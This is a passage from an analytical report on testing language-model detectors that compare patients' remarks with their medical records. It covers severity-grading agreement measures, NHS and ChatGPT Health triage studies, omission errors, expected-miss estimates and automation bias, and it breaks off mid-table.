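The detector produced 1,124 results for memories from these sessions. It classed 83.3% as having no clinical relevance, 16.6% (about 187) as information gaps and less than 1% as agreement. It reported no contradictions. The researchers reviewed the information gaps by hand and found they concerned real clinical matters, such as symptoms and medication changes. They conclude that the detector doesn't invent conflicts.

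The detector reported no contradictions in a large amount of small talk, which is reassuring, but the results don't yield a specificity figure. The researchers paired real patients with simulated records, so nobody knows how many of the flags would have been false alarms when checked against the patients' own records. Specificity would be about 83% if all 187 flags were false alarms and 100% if none were. This range assumes that the other 937 results were correct, but the researchers don't report checking them for missed discrepancies.

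Agreement was rare for the same reason. Many of a patient's remarks about drugs and diagnoses should match entries in their own record, and the detector would have to recognise those matches to avoid needless flags. The real sessions hardly tested this, but matched controls like the one for the lisinopril case would test it.

### From noticing a problem to identifying it

The best evidence on the gap between the any-flag test and the right-problem test comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025, to review real patients' records for medication problems. The model received only coded entries, without free-text notes or any conversation with the patient.

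The researchers chose 300 patients from Cheshire and Merseyside to cover simple and complex cases, and dropped 23 because of poor data. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then judged the model's output for the remaining 277. The clinician found that 206 of them had a problem that called for action:

| Result for the 206 patients with a problem | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model flagged at least one problem | 206 | 100% |
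| It identified all the problems correctly | 121 | 58.7% |
| It also proposed the correct action | 71 | 34.5% |

The model flagged every patient with a problem by the any-flag standard, but its output met the strictest standard for only about a third of them. It also correctly raised no flags for 59 of the 71 patients without a problem, so its output was entirely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

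The model missed problems despite its perfect sensitivity. In 28 of the 206 patients, everything it flagged was correct, but it overlooked something else that the clinician found. These patients still count as successes if the test is whether the model raised any flag. By the same test, if a patient mentions a new supplement and a stopped blood thinner in conversation, a detector that flags only the supplement would count as successful.

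Of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues counted, only 25 (14%) were factual errors. In one, the model wrongly identified a brand of heart drug as containing an opioid. Far more often, the model misapplied a correct rule. One woman had prescriptions for ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg, and the model advised stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. She needed both to make up her 3.75 mg dose, because no single tablet contains that amount. Another patient, aged 80 and frail, had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. It detected a real change in what she took but did not account for the possibility that the change was deliberate.

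A clinician judged that 48.3% of these failures would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm if somebody followed the model's advice without checking it. One failure, advice to stop the heart drug verapamil at once, could have caused severe harm.

The 100% figure is probably too high. The only reviewer, a clinician, saw the model's output while reviewing each patient, which makes it easier to agree with a flag and harder to notice what the model missed. When the researchers ran the model ten more times on each patient, it again flagged the initially flagged patients in 96.4% of runs. At that rate, another run should flag about 199 of the 206 patients.

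The model's answers were less stable for patients it had initially passed, and it flagged them in 37.1% of the repeat runs. Such random variation might also explain the six discrepancies that the Verily detector found only with extracted memories. The detector had missed 38 discrepancies with perfect memories, so it would have needed to change its answer on only 16% of them to find these six. Pugh and colleagues report no repeat runs that could separate chance from the effect of wording.

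A medication review is harder than checking a single remark, so a discrepancy detector would probably get a higher share of results fully correct. The NHS model also did worse with complex patients. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined finding the right problems with proposing the right action, was 0.83 for patients taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. The simulated patients in the Verily test have seven drugs on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the real patients in the MedTrue trial, so the Verily results may overstate performance for patients with the most drugs.

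## Measuring agreement on severity

A detector has to grade the severity of each discrepancy it finds, because the grade determines who sees the flag and how soon. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a service could send safety-critical findings straight to the care team, have the assistant ask the patient about moderate ones, and log minor information gaps for the next scheduled visit. Because the Verily prompt doesn't include a safety-critical label, a service that used it could sort flags only by severity. If the detector found the stopped lisinopril but graded it "low", the patient's doctor might not hear about it for months.

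### Three measures of agreement

Researchers test severity grades by comparing them with reference grades. If low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3, with s as the system's grade and r as the reference grade, the two simplest measures are:

```
exact agreement             =  cases where s = r  /  all cases
within-one-level agreement  =  cases where |s − r| ≤ 1  /  all cases
```

Exact agreement counts every error the same, whether the system grades a high-severity case medium or low. Within-one-level agreement ignores errors of one level, so on a three-level scale it counts only high-severity cases graded low and low-severity cases graded high as errors.

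Neither measure allows for agreement by chance. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, does:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is the exact agreement two graders would reach if each kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

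Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, also penalises large errors more than small ones:

```
weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w(i,j) × O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) × E(i,j)

linear weights:     w(i,j) = |i − j| / (k − 1)
quadratic weights:  w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²
```

Here O(i,j) is the share of cases that the system graded i and the reference graded j. E(i,j) is the share expected by chance, which is the system's overall share of grade i times the reference's overall share of grade j. The number of grades is k, and both sums run over every pair of grades. On a three-level scale, confusing low with high counts twice as much as a one-step error under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights.

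A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless researchers report the weights. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how serious language models' errors are, two model judges scored the same 60,568 answers on a nine-level scale. Their kappa was 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic ones.

Results from emergency triage give some idea of what a good value is. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) tested models on 72,444 cases from a hospital in Bordeaux. The selected model reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.718 against the urgency levels staff had recorded. Earlier studies found values of 0.61 to 0.81 between human experts using structured triage systems.

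### The Verily detector's grades

Given perfect memories, the Verily detector came within one level of the reference grade in 81.5% of the 243 scenarios (95% confidence interval 76.5% to 86.4%). It matched the grade exactly in 28.0% (22.6% to 33.7%). The first figure sounds respectable until one compares it with a program that gives every case the same grade. On the test set's 119 low-severity, 71 medium-severity and 53 high-severity scenarios, constant answers would score as follows:

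| Grader | Within one level | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Verily detector, perfect memories | 81.5% | 28.0% |
| Verily detector, full pipeline | 67.1% | 25.5% |
| Always "low" | 78.2% | 49.0% |
| Always "medium" | 100% | 29.2% |
| Always "high" | 51.0% | 21.8% |

Always answering "medium" beats the detector on both measures, and always answering "low" gets far more grades exactly right.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector because it seems to count the 38 scenarios in which the detector raised no flag as disagreements on severity. Pugh and colleagues don't state how they scored the severity of missed discrepancies, so this is an inference from their figures. An exact agreement of 28.0% corresponds to 68 of all 243 scenarios, whereas no whole number out of the 205 detected ones rounds to 28.0%. The full pipeline's results also fit this inference, since it detected 33 fewer discrepancies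 than the detector did with perfect memories and graded 35 fewer within one level.

If misses did count as wrong grades, the 205 discrepancies found with perfect memories break down like this:

- 68 had the right grade (33%)
- 130 were one level off (63%)
- 7 were two levels off (3%)

Within-one-level agreement on detected cases would then be about 97%, still below the 100% from always answering "medium". Always answering "medium" would get 29% of these cases exactly right, and always answering "low" would get 49% exactly right.

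On the same assumption, the detector must have graded many scenarios "medium". Of the 205 detected scenarios, 146 were low or high severity. At most 68 of those had the right grade and at most 7 were two levels off, so the detector must have graded at least 71 "medium". Only 68 grades were correct in total, so it must have graded at least 32 of the 100 detected low-severity scenarios too high. Pugh and colleagues describe such overestimates, which pull grades toward the middle, as occasional. They also found that the detector tended to underestimate complicated cases, which also pulls grades toward the middle. One example was a patient with high blood pressure and a recent procedure who was planning intense exercise.

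Language models show the same tendency in triage. *ALLMTS* (2026) reran two earlier triage methods with GPT-5.2 and found that both tended to choose the middle of the scale and to overstate urgency. One method used only four levels, which hid some of the crowding a finer scale would have shown, and a three-level scale would presumably hide more.

Pugh and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5.4 doesn't cover severity, so it is unclear whether a newer model would grade any better.

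Within-one-level agreement also overstates how closely the two practitioners who checked the answer key for extraction agreed. Their accuracy ratings were never more than one level apart, but neither used the lowest of the three ratings, so they could not have differed by two levels. On relevance, both rated 99% of the memories at least "useful", the middle rating, so they could have differed by two levels on very few memories.

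The practitioners' agreement on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure designed for cases where raters agree most of the time, was 0.80 for accuracy and 0.67 for relevance. These figures are better evidence that the practitioners agreed.

### Two systems with the same scores

Suppose two systems each grade the same 100 discrepancies, of which 30 are low severity, 40 medium and 30 high. System A tends to grade too high and system B too low.

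| Reference grade | A: low | A: medium | A: high | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (30) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium (40) | 2 | 26 | 12 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| High (30) | 0 | 3 | 27 | 3 | 15 | 12 |

Both systems have 65% exact agreement and 97% agreement within one level. Their weighted kappas are also identical, at 0.62 with quadratic weights and 0.54 with linear weights. But A grades 3 of the 30 high-severity cases (10%) too low, while B grades 18 of them (60%) too low.

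If a clinician reviewed flags the same day only when they were graded "high", A would send 42 flags, 27 of them for high-severity discrepancies. B would send 14, of which 12 were high severity. B would give the clinician much less to read, but would leave 18 high-severity discrepancies for a later day. None of the agreement measures distinguishes between the two systems, because they all treat grading too high and grading too low as equally bad.

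*AcuityBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the urgency of health problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro understated urgency least often but overstated it fairly often, while GPT-5-mini overstated it least often but understated it more often than Gemini did.

A safety score can fail to penalize a model for rating urgent cases one level too low. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tests triage on 200 written cases from Nigerian primary care, with three levels of urgency. The first version's safety score was the share of the most urgent cases that a model did not send to the lowest level, "treat here". A model that put all 100 of these cases in the middle level would have scored 100%. The new version keeps the measure but labels it "lenient".

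### What a test should report

The most useful result to publish is the full table of reference grades against system grades, with an extra column for discrepancies the system didn't flag, because readers can calculate every other measure from it. With perfect memories, the Verily detector flagged 46 of the 53 high-severity scenarios, but the study doesn't show how many of those 46 it graded low or medium. A service that planned to alert clinicians only to high-severity flags would need that number more than either of the published severity scores.

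From the table, researchers can calculate an under-grading rate:

```
under-grading rate = high-severity cases flagged as low or medium
                     / all high-severity cases flagged
```

Missed cases should be counted separately from under-graded ones, because a developer might fix under-grading by defining the grades better, whereas missed cases may need better extraction. Estimating the under-grading rate precisely also takes many cases. If a detector flagged 50 high-severity discrepancies and under-graded 10 of them, the 20% rate would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

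Some triage studies already report the direction of errors. *ELICITED* (2026), which tests models on triage conversations based on health records, reports a quadratic weighted kappa and the share of cases in which the model understated urgency. On the 50 scenarios in *ALLMTS*, one of the two older methods understated urgency in 10% of cases and overstated it in 20%, while the other understated it in 18% and overstated it in 24%.

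Weighted kappa is worth adding because it gives no credit for constant answers. A system that always answers "medium" agrees with the reference grades exactly as much as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0, despite its 100% within-one-level agreement. But kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so it is safest to compare systems on the same test set. Researchers should also report the scores for constant answers, which are quick to calculate and would have shown that 81.5% was not a strong result.

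### Defining the grades

The published Verily prompt includes an instruction to assess severity as low, medium or high but doesn't define the three grades. GPT-4o graded without the description in Pugh and colleagues' paper, and its grades were compared with Gemini's. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how the two models interpreted the grades.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much models' severity grades can differ without shared definitions. They were building a benchmark of errors in clinical notes and wanted to grade each error's importance as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models gave the same grade to 66% of 171 items. Chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement, so kappa was only 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31). Most of the disagreements were in the same direction,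 as 37 of the 52 items that one model graded supporting were graded critical by the other.

The researchers then wrote a rubric with examples of each grade and four steps to follow in order:

1. If a competent doctor might act differently because of the error, grade it critical.
2. If the error removes a safeguard or creates a later risk, for instance by omitting an allergy, grade it critical.
3. If it makes the note a materially worse record, grade it supporting.
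4. Otherwise, grade it peripheral.

With the rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66 (0.59 to 0.73). But the graders had also changed. The first two were successive versions from one model family, while the second two came from different families and graded 683 items. When Fox and colleagues applied the rubric in the original, harder design, kappa was still 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement.

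Two clinicians also graded errors from the team's study of AI scribes without seeing the rubric-based grades. One, who had no other part in the research, matched 9 of 12 exactly. The other, a physician among the authors, matched 16 of 20. Together they matched 25 of 32 (78%), although with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 89%. Neither was ever more than one level off, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than the exact matches because the scale has only three levels. When they differed from the rubric, the outside clinician always graded lower (three errors) and the author always graded higher (four errors).

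Consistent grades can still be too high. On 472 of the items, one model graded 64% critical with the rubric and 51% without it. The physician author also re-graded ten facts that the team's software had reported missing from notes and graded critical. Working blind, the physician graded one of them critical. After seeing the software's grades and the context, the physician accepted six of the critical grades and considered all ten facts clinically important. A detector with a similar rubric might send clinicians many flags marked "high" that they would rate one level lower.

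The rubric also requires graders to choose the lower grade when they are torn between two. This makes sense in research, where the aim was to avoid inflating severity figures. For a detector used with patients, choosing the higher grade may be safer, because some extra reading for a clinician is less harmful than leaving a serious discrepancy unreviewed for weeks.

Even careful definitions can lead to different grades for the same case. The man who stopped his amlodipine would be a high-severity case by Pugh and colleagues' description, because he stopped a prescribed drug without advice. Fox and colleagues' first step would make the case critical, because his doctor would probably act differently if told. A scale based on possible harm could put it in the middle, because a few weeks of raised blood pressure are unlikely to cause a crisis in most people. Developers have to decide whether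 a grade stands for possible harm or for the need to act, and use the same meaning in the prompt and the reference labels.

### Clinical harm scales

Doctors and pharmacists have graded medication discrepancies by possible harm for at least two decades. Cornish, Knowles and colleagues (2005), in *Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission*, compared what doctors ordered for 151 patients at a Toronto hospital with thorough histories of what the patients took at home. They found 140 unintended discrepancies, and three physicians sorted them into three classes:

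| Class | Potential harm | Example | Discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause discomfort or deterioration | Takes 10 mg of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but the order is for 20 mg | 86 (61.4%) |
| 2 | Moderate discomfort or deterioration | Takes atenolol, a heart drug, once a day, but the order is for twice a day | 46 (32.9%) |
| 3 | Severe discomfort or deterioration | Has bleeding in the gut, and the order is for ramipril, a blood-pressure drug the patient has never taken | 8 (5.7%) |

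In one of the eight class 3 cases, a patient came in with a stroke, and the admission orders included propafenone, which controls heart rhythm. The patient had stopped taking it several months earlier, but the record still listed it.

The scale transfers easily to a discrepancy detector, but the three physicians often disagreed when using it. Their kappa was 0.26 (0.16 to 0.36), though they easily reached consensus after discussing the cases. Becerra-Camargo, Martínez-Martínez and García-Jiménez (2015), in *The effect on potential adverse drug events of a pharmacist-acquired medication history*, adapted the same scale for a trial in three Bogotá hospitals. Two clinical pharmacists graded the discrepancies, and their kappa was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.96). Different raters, cases and summaries may all have contributed to the gap, so a developer who borrows the scale can't assume the same reliability.

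The mix of cases varied just as much. In Toronto, 5.7% of the discrepancies were in the top class, compared with 23.9% in Bogotá. Always answering "class 1" would be right for 61% of the Toronto cases but only 33% of the Bogotá cases, and within one level for 94% and 76%, respectively.

Another widely used scale is the *Medication Error Index* from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). It sorts errors by factors such as whether they reached the patient and how much harm they did. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 people from organisations that used an error-reporting system sorted 27 scenarios into the index's nine categories, with a kappa of 0.61. Reducing the categories to six by merging similar ones raised kappa to 0.74. Some participants also had a step-by-step algorithm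 on paper or on a computer, but it made no difference, perhaps because the index already defines each category.

Definitions didn't produce agreement everywhere. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 Korean nurses to grade nine incidents using criteria based on the same index. Nearly all the nurses had received patient safety training, but their kappa was only 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose the top category, which covers errors that may have contributed to a death. The index also doesn't suit a discrepancy detector well, because it mostly grades harm that has already happened, while a detector has to estimate what could happen if nobody acts.

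A method from France would suit a detector better. Doerper, Godet and colleagues (2015), in *Development and multi-centre evaluation of a method for assessing the severity*, combined a list of high-risk drugs with a clinical algorithm to grade the potential harm from errors found during medication reconciliation. Practitioners from seven hospitals graded errors from 70 patients aged 65 or older. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was above 0.60 in every comparison and above 0.80 in most. These values aren't directly comparable with the kappas above. The method also covers only drugs, so a coaching service would have to add rules for allergies, symptoms and diagnoses.

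Since clinicians' agreement varies so widely, the reference grades for a detector should come from at least two clinicians who grade every case separately before they discuss it. At two minutes a case, grading the 243 Verily scenarios would take each clinician about eight hours. Researchers could then report the kappa between the clinicians beside the detector's. A detector that scored 0.30 against one clinician might be grading about as well as a second clinician would if the clinicians' own kappa were 0.26, but it would clearly be failing if theirs were 0.83.

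## How a missed flag can harm patients in coaching and triage

A detector can miss a serious discrepancy, or grade it too low for anyone to read it in time, without the patient coming to harm. An injury usually requires a whole sequence of events:

1. The patient's account and the record differ on something dangerous.
2. The detector raises no flag.
3. The assistant gives advice based on whichever account is wrong.
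4. Nobody else notices, such as a doctor, a pharmacist or a relative.
5. The patient acts on the advice.

Even then, the patient may be lucky. Someone with a peanut allergy can eat a peanut butter bar and get only a rash.

An assistant that misses a discrepancy can rely on the record and suggest a higher dose of amlodipine to a man who no longer takes any, or rely on the patient and approve the peanut butter bar because he denied having allergies. Some advice, such as a suggestion to take a gentle walk, is safe whichever account is right. Pugh and colleagues replayed finished conversations and did not test what happens after detection, so their results don't show how often a miss would lead to bad advice.

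When a model fails to flag a discrepancy, people have nothing to question, and asking the model how sure it is may not reveal the error. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they understated an emergency.

Patients may not notice weak advice either. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's experimental health agent with two simpler systems. Users scored the agent 4.6% higher on average, while health experts who read the same conversations scored it 17.1% higher. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that if bad advice hurts someone, there is no record of the harm outside the platform and no channel for reporting it.

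### A stopped heart drug in coaching

Suppose a man with coronary heart disease tells his coaching app that he has felt less sluggish since he stopped taking metoprolol, and that he wants to try uphill running intervals. Metoprolol is a beta-blocker, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The extractor stores only that he has more energy and wants harder workouts. His record still lists the drug as active, so the app plans the intervals as if he were still taking it.

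A good detector might still flag the intervals as risky for someone with heart disease. But his doctor wouldn't learn from that flag that he had stopped the drug, which is dangerous in itself. The US labels for metoprolol and similar drugs warn against stopping them suddenly, because some people with coronary disease have had worse chest pain or a heart attack afterwards.

How long there is to correct the missed flag depends on the drug. The man who stopped amlodipine could have weeks, during which he might see his doctor, report high readings or fail to collect a refill, but the most dangerous period for the man who stopped metoprolol may come within days.

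A coach also gets more than one chance to hear about the problem. The full Verily pipeline missed 24.1% of safety-critical remarks. At that rate, a detector would miss two mentions in a row only 5.8% of the time if the misses were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because a patient tends to describe a problem the same way each time and the same extraction prompt processes both remarks.

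### An unrecorded blood thinner in triage

Suppose a 78-year-old woman trips, hits her head on a door frame and asks a triage assistant whether she needs to see anyone. She has a slight headache and mentions that she took her tablets as usual, including Eliquis, a brand of the blood thinner apixaban. A heart clinic prescribed it, but she never connected that clinic to the app, so the drug isn't in the record the assistant can read.

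If the detector misses this information gap, an assistant that relies on the recorded drug list may tell her to rest at home and watch for drowsiness or vomiting. That advice could be reasonable for a younger person with the same bump and no blood thinner, but blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding inside the skull, and doctors are much more likely to order a scan for someone who takes one. A bleed can grow over several hours with few early signs, and a woman who lives alone may be too drowsy to notice that she is getting worse.

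| | Stopped metoprolol | Unrecorded blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | He still takes the drug | She takes no blood thinner |
| Likely advice | Start the intervals | Rest at home |
| Time to correct it | Days, or weeks for some other drugs | Hours |
| Later chances to notice | Next session, home readings, a missed refill | A relative, or worsening symptoms |
| Question that would reveal it | "Have you stopped or changed any drugs?" | "Do you take a blood thinner?" |

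A triage service often has only one conversation in which to catch a discrepancy between what a patient says and what their record shows. The patient may also have nobody else to ask, since about 70% of health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, according to Digital Health Insights.

One line in a prompt can instruct the model to ask everyone with a head injury about blood thinners, including patients who never mention them.

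### The ChatGPT Health triage test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is the best-known test of triage advice from a consumer assistant. Each prompt contained all the facts of the case, and ChatGPT Health had no second account to compare them with, so the study did not test record discrepancies. The results are relevant to the third step above because they show how an assistant can give unsafe advice even when it has the facts.

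The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They gave each of these 60 vignettes to ChatGPT Health in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether the prompt included a misleading comment such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level:

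| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the case in 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases (64.8%), mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment, and never recommended the emergency department. Some news reports misstated the over-triage result. For example, Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the 64.8% of responses advised immediate care.

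The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma response, the model identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other five errors were among 32 ketoacidosis responses, a rate of 16%. ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

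The misleading comments had an effect in the other 30 vignettes, where the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels. ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 32 of 240 responses with a comment (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). The paper's abstract links this to friends or family playing down symptoms and reports that most shifts were towards less urgent care. However, only 21 of the 40 shifts were in that direction, and the comments included both false alarms and false reassurance. Of the 32 changed answers, 30 were still acceptable to the physicians. The comments clearly made the advice less stable, but the evidence that they made it less urgent is weak.

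Test results usually helped, raising overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. But all five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory results. In another scenario, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which are irrelevant to his risk of suicide. These are only two scenarios, but they suggest that reassuring entries in a connected record could sometimes make an assistant's advice less safe.

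### Criticism, OpenAI's response and later tests

The most detailed criticism is about the format. The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one variation of each vignette to six other models in several formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged:

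- 17% of responses with the original prompt
- 50% when the researchers rewrote the case in a patient's words and let the model answer freely
- 21% when they used the same rewritten case but required a single letter

All the under-triaged free-text answers fell into the 24-to-48-hour category, but they told the patient to be seen that day, and often to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the symptoms returned. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If that view is right, most of the 33 errors in the original study were defensible advice.

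This doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, though, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through their programming interfaces, not the product itself. Each format also produced new answers, so they can't tell whether the advice or its scoring changed. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation rescued the models' performance. They withdrew that as a general claim in the current version because, across all 60 vignettes, free-text answers to patient-style messages were slightly less accurate than answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%).

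OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower made a similar objection, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Medical Economics reported that the company designed the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients give less complete information than the vignettes did, so performance is unlikely to be better in practice. Follow-up questions could supply the missing information, but only if the assistant asks them. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of the free-text answers included a direct question.

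Nobody seems to have published a retest of ChatGPT Health itself. The January test ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model, and OpenAI has released several stronger ones since. The researchers plan to test updated versions and study medication safety, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

Newer models still under-triage some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Under-triage occurred in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5 (8%), 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash (16%) and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1 (22%). The questions differ from those in the *Nature Medicine* study, so these figures can't show how much the technology has improved.

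### Omissions in medical advice

A missed flag is an error of omission, and omissions seem to be the main danger in medical advice from language models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 100 cases, and 1,000 variants of them, built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The benchmark counts leaving out an appropriate action as an omission and recommending an inappropriate one as a commission.

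The latest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. All six models tested in *IatroBench* (2026) also scored higher for harm from omissions than from commissions.

The 80% figure partly reflects the scoring. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The benchmark gives the model only one description of the patient, so it doesn't test whether a model notices a conflict between two descriptions. The result does support the more general point that checking only what an assistant wrote would miss most of its serious errors.

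Newer systems may omit less. Google DeepMind used an adapted version of the benchmark to test its AI co-clinician, which answers doctors' questions, and found no critical errors in 97 of 98 primary care queries. But Google DeepMind was testing its own system, and doctors may phrase their questions more completely than patients do.

Google's health agent, described in *Nature* in October 2026, is closer to a coaching app. Part of the agent wrote health summaries for 30 people from their questionnaires, Fitbit data and blood tests. Clinicians judged that 83% of the summaries had no or minimal potential for harm, 15% had potential for mild harm and 2% had potential for moderate to severe harm. Heydari and colleagues ran these tests on Gemini 2 models, which are now old.

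The agent received blood test results but no other medical records. Because it had no coded list of drugs or allergies, the study could not show whether it would notice that a patient had stopped a prescribed drug or denied a recorded allergy. Heydari and colleagues describe the agent as a research prototype, not a triage system, and write that future safeguards, such as handing high-risk questions to a clinician, will need testing for false reassurance. That testing would matter most for the woman with the head injury, because her summary could omit her blood thinner even if everything in it were accurate.

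### How many misses to expect

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a service runs 10,000 sessions and 1% of them contain a safety-critical discrepancy, which makes 100. The Verily recall figures then give the following numbers:

| Detector | Safety recall | Expected misses | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | |
| Full pipeline | 75.9% | 24 | 16–34 |
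| Perfect memories | 86.7% | 13 | 6–21 |

The 1% is an assumption. Most patients in the MedTrue trial had an outdated drug on their list, but few such errors are dangerous, and fewer still would come up in a given session. The full pipeline would miss about two cases in 10,000 sessions if the true share were 0.1%, and about 120 if it were 5%. The recall figures also count any flag as a success, so the number of dangers that clinicians never learn about could be higher.

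These are misses, not injuries. To estimate injuries, one would have to multiply by the chance of each later step:

```
expected injuries = misses × a × n × p × h

a = chance that the advice relies on the wrong account
n = chance that nobody else notices
p = chance that the patient acts on the advice
h = chance that acting on it causes an injury
```

Each chance applies only to cases that have passed the earlier steps. With invented values of 0.5 for a, n and p, and 0.1 for h, the 24 misses would lead to about 0.3 injuries in 10,000 sessions, or one in every 33,000. With 0.8 for the first three and 0.3 for h, they would lead to 3.7 injuries, about 12 times as many. Both sets of values are plausible, and no published data seem to favour either for coaching.

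Neither the Verily study nor any of the tests above followed real patients, so none of them measured injuries. The severe errors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark and the harm ratings of Google's summaries also reflect judgements about what could happen.

### Relying on a detector that misses things

A nurse who knows that software compares every conversation with the record may stop asking patients about their medications. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and do less of one's own checking.

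David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University tested how software warnings affect electronic prescribing in 2017. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system, sometimes with software that warned of prescribing errors and sometimes without. The students missed fewer errors when the software warned them correctly, but when it failed to warn them, they missed more than when they had no software. Because they were students in a simulation, experienced clinicians might rely on the software less, or more if they are in a hurry.

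There is less direct evidence for language models. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote management plans, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The plans written with AI were better. But no group received deliberately incomplete advice, so the study can't show whether physicians overlooked more when the model left something out. Wu and colleagues warn that a trusted but incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one.

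The physicians also left many of the model's good suggestions out of their plans. A busy clinician may likewise fail to act on a flag, and the patient could be harmed even though the detector worked.

Nobody seems to have repeated the prescribing experiment with a discrepancy detector. A fairly simple version would give nurses the same conversations and records with a working detector, one that misses certain conflicts, or no detector, and count the conflicts the nurses find.

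### Whether an imperfect check is better than none

There is a good case for using a detector that misses a quarter of dangers. In the estimate above, it would cut undetected discrepancies from 100 to 24, while a service that waited for perfect recall would leave all 100 undetected. Wu and colleagues make a related argument about medical advice. Giving no advice had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for any system they tested.

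This argument works if the conversations would take place anyway, but it is weaker as a reason to launch a new coaching service. Without the app, the man who stopped metoprolol might never have had a plan for uphill intervals, and the woman with the head injury might have phoned a nurse.

The argument also assumes that other checks stay as good as they were. Suppose nurses, pharmacists and relatives catch some of the same 100 dangers, independently of the detector:

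| Share caught by other checks | Left without a detector | Left with a detector (75.9% recall) |
|---|---|---|
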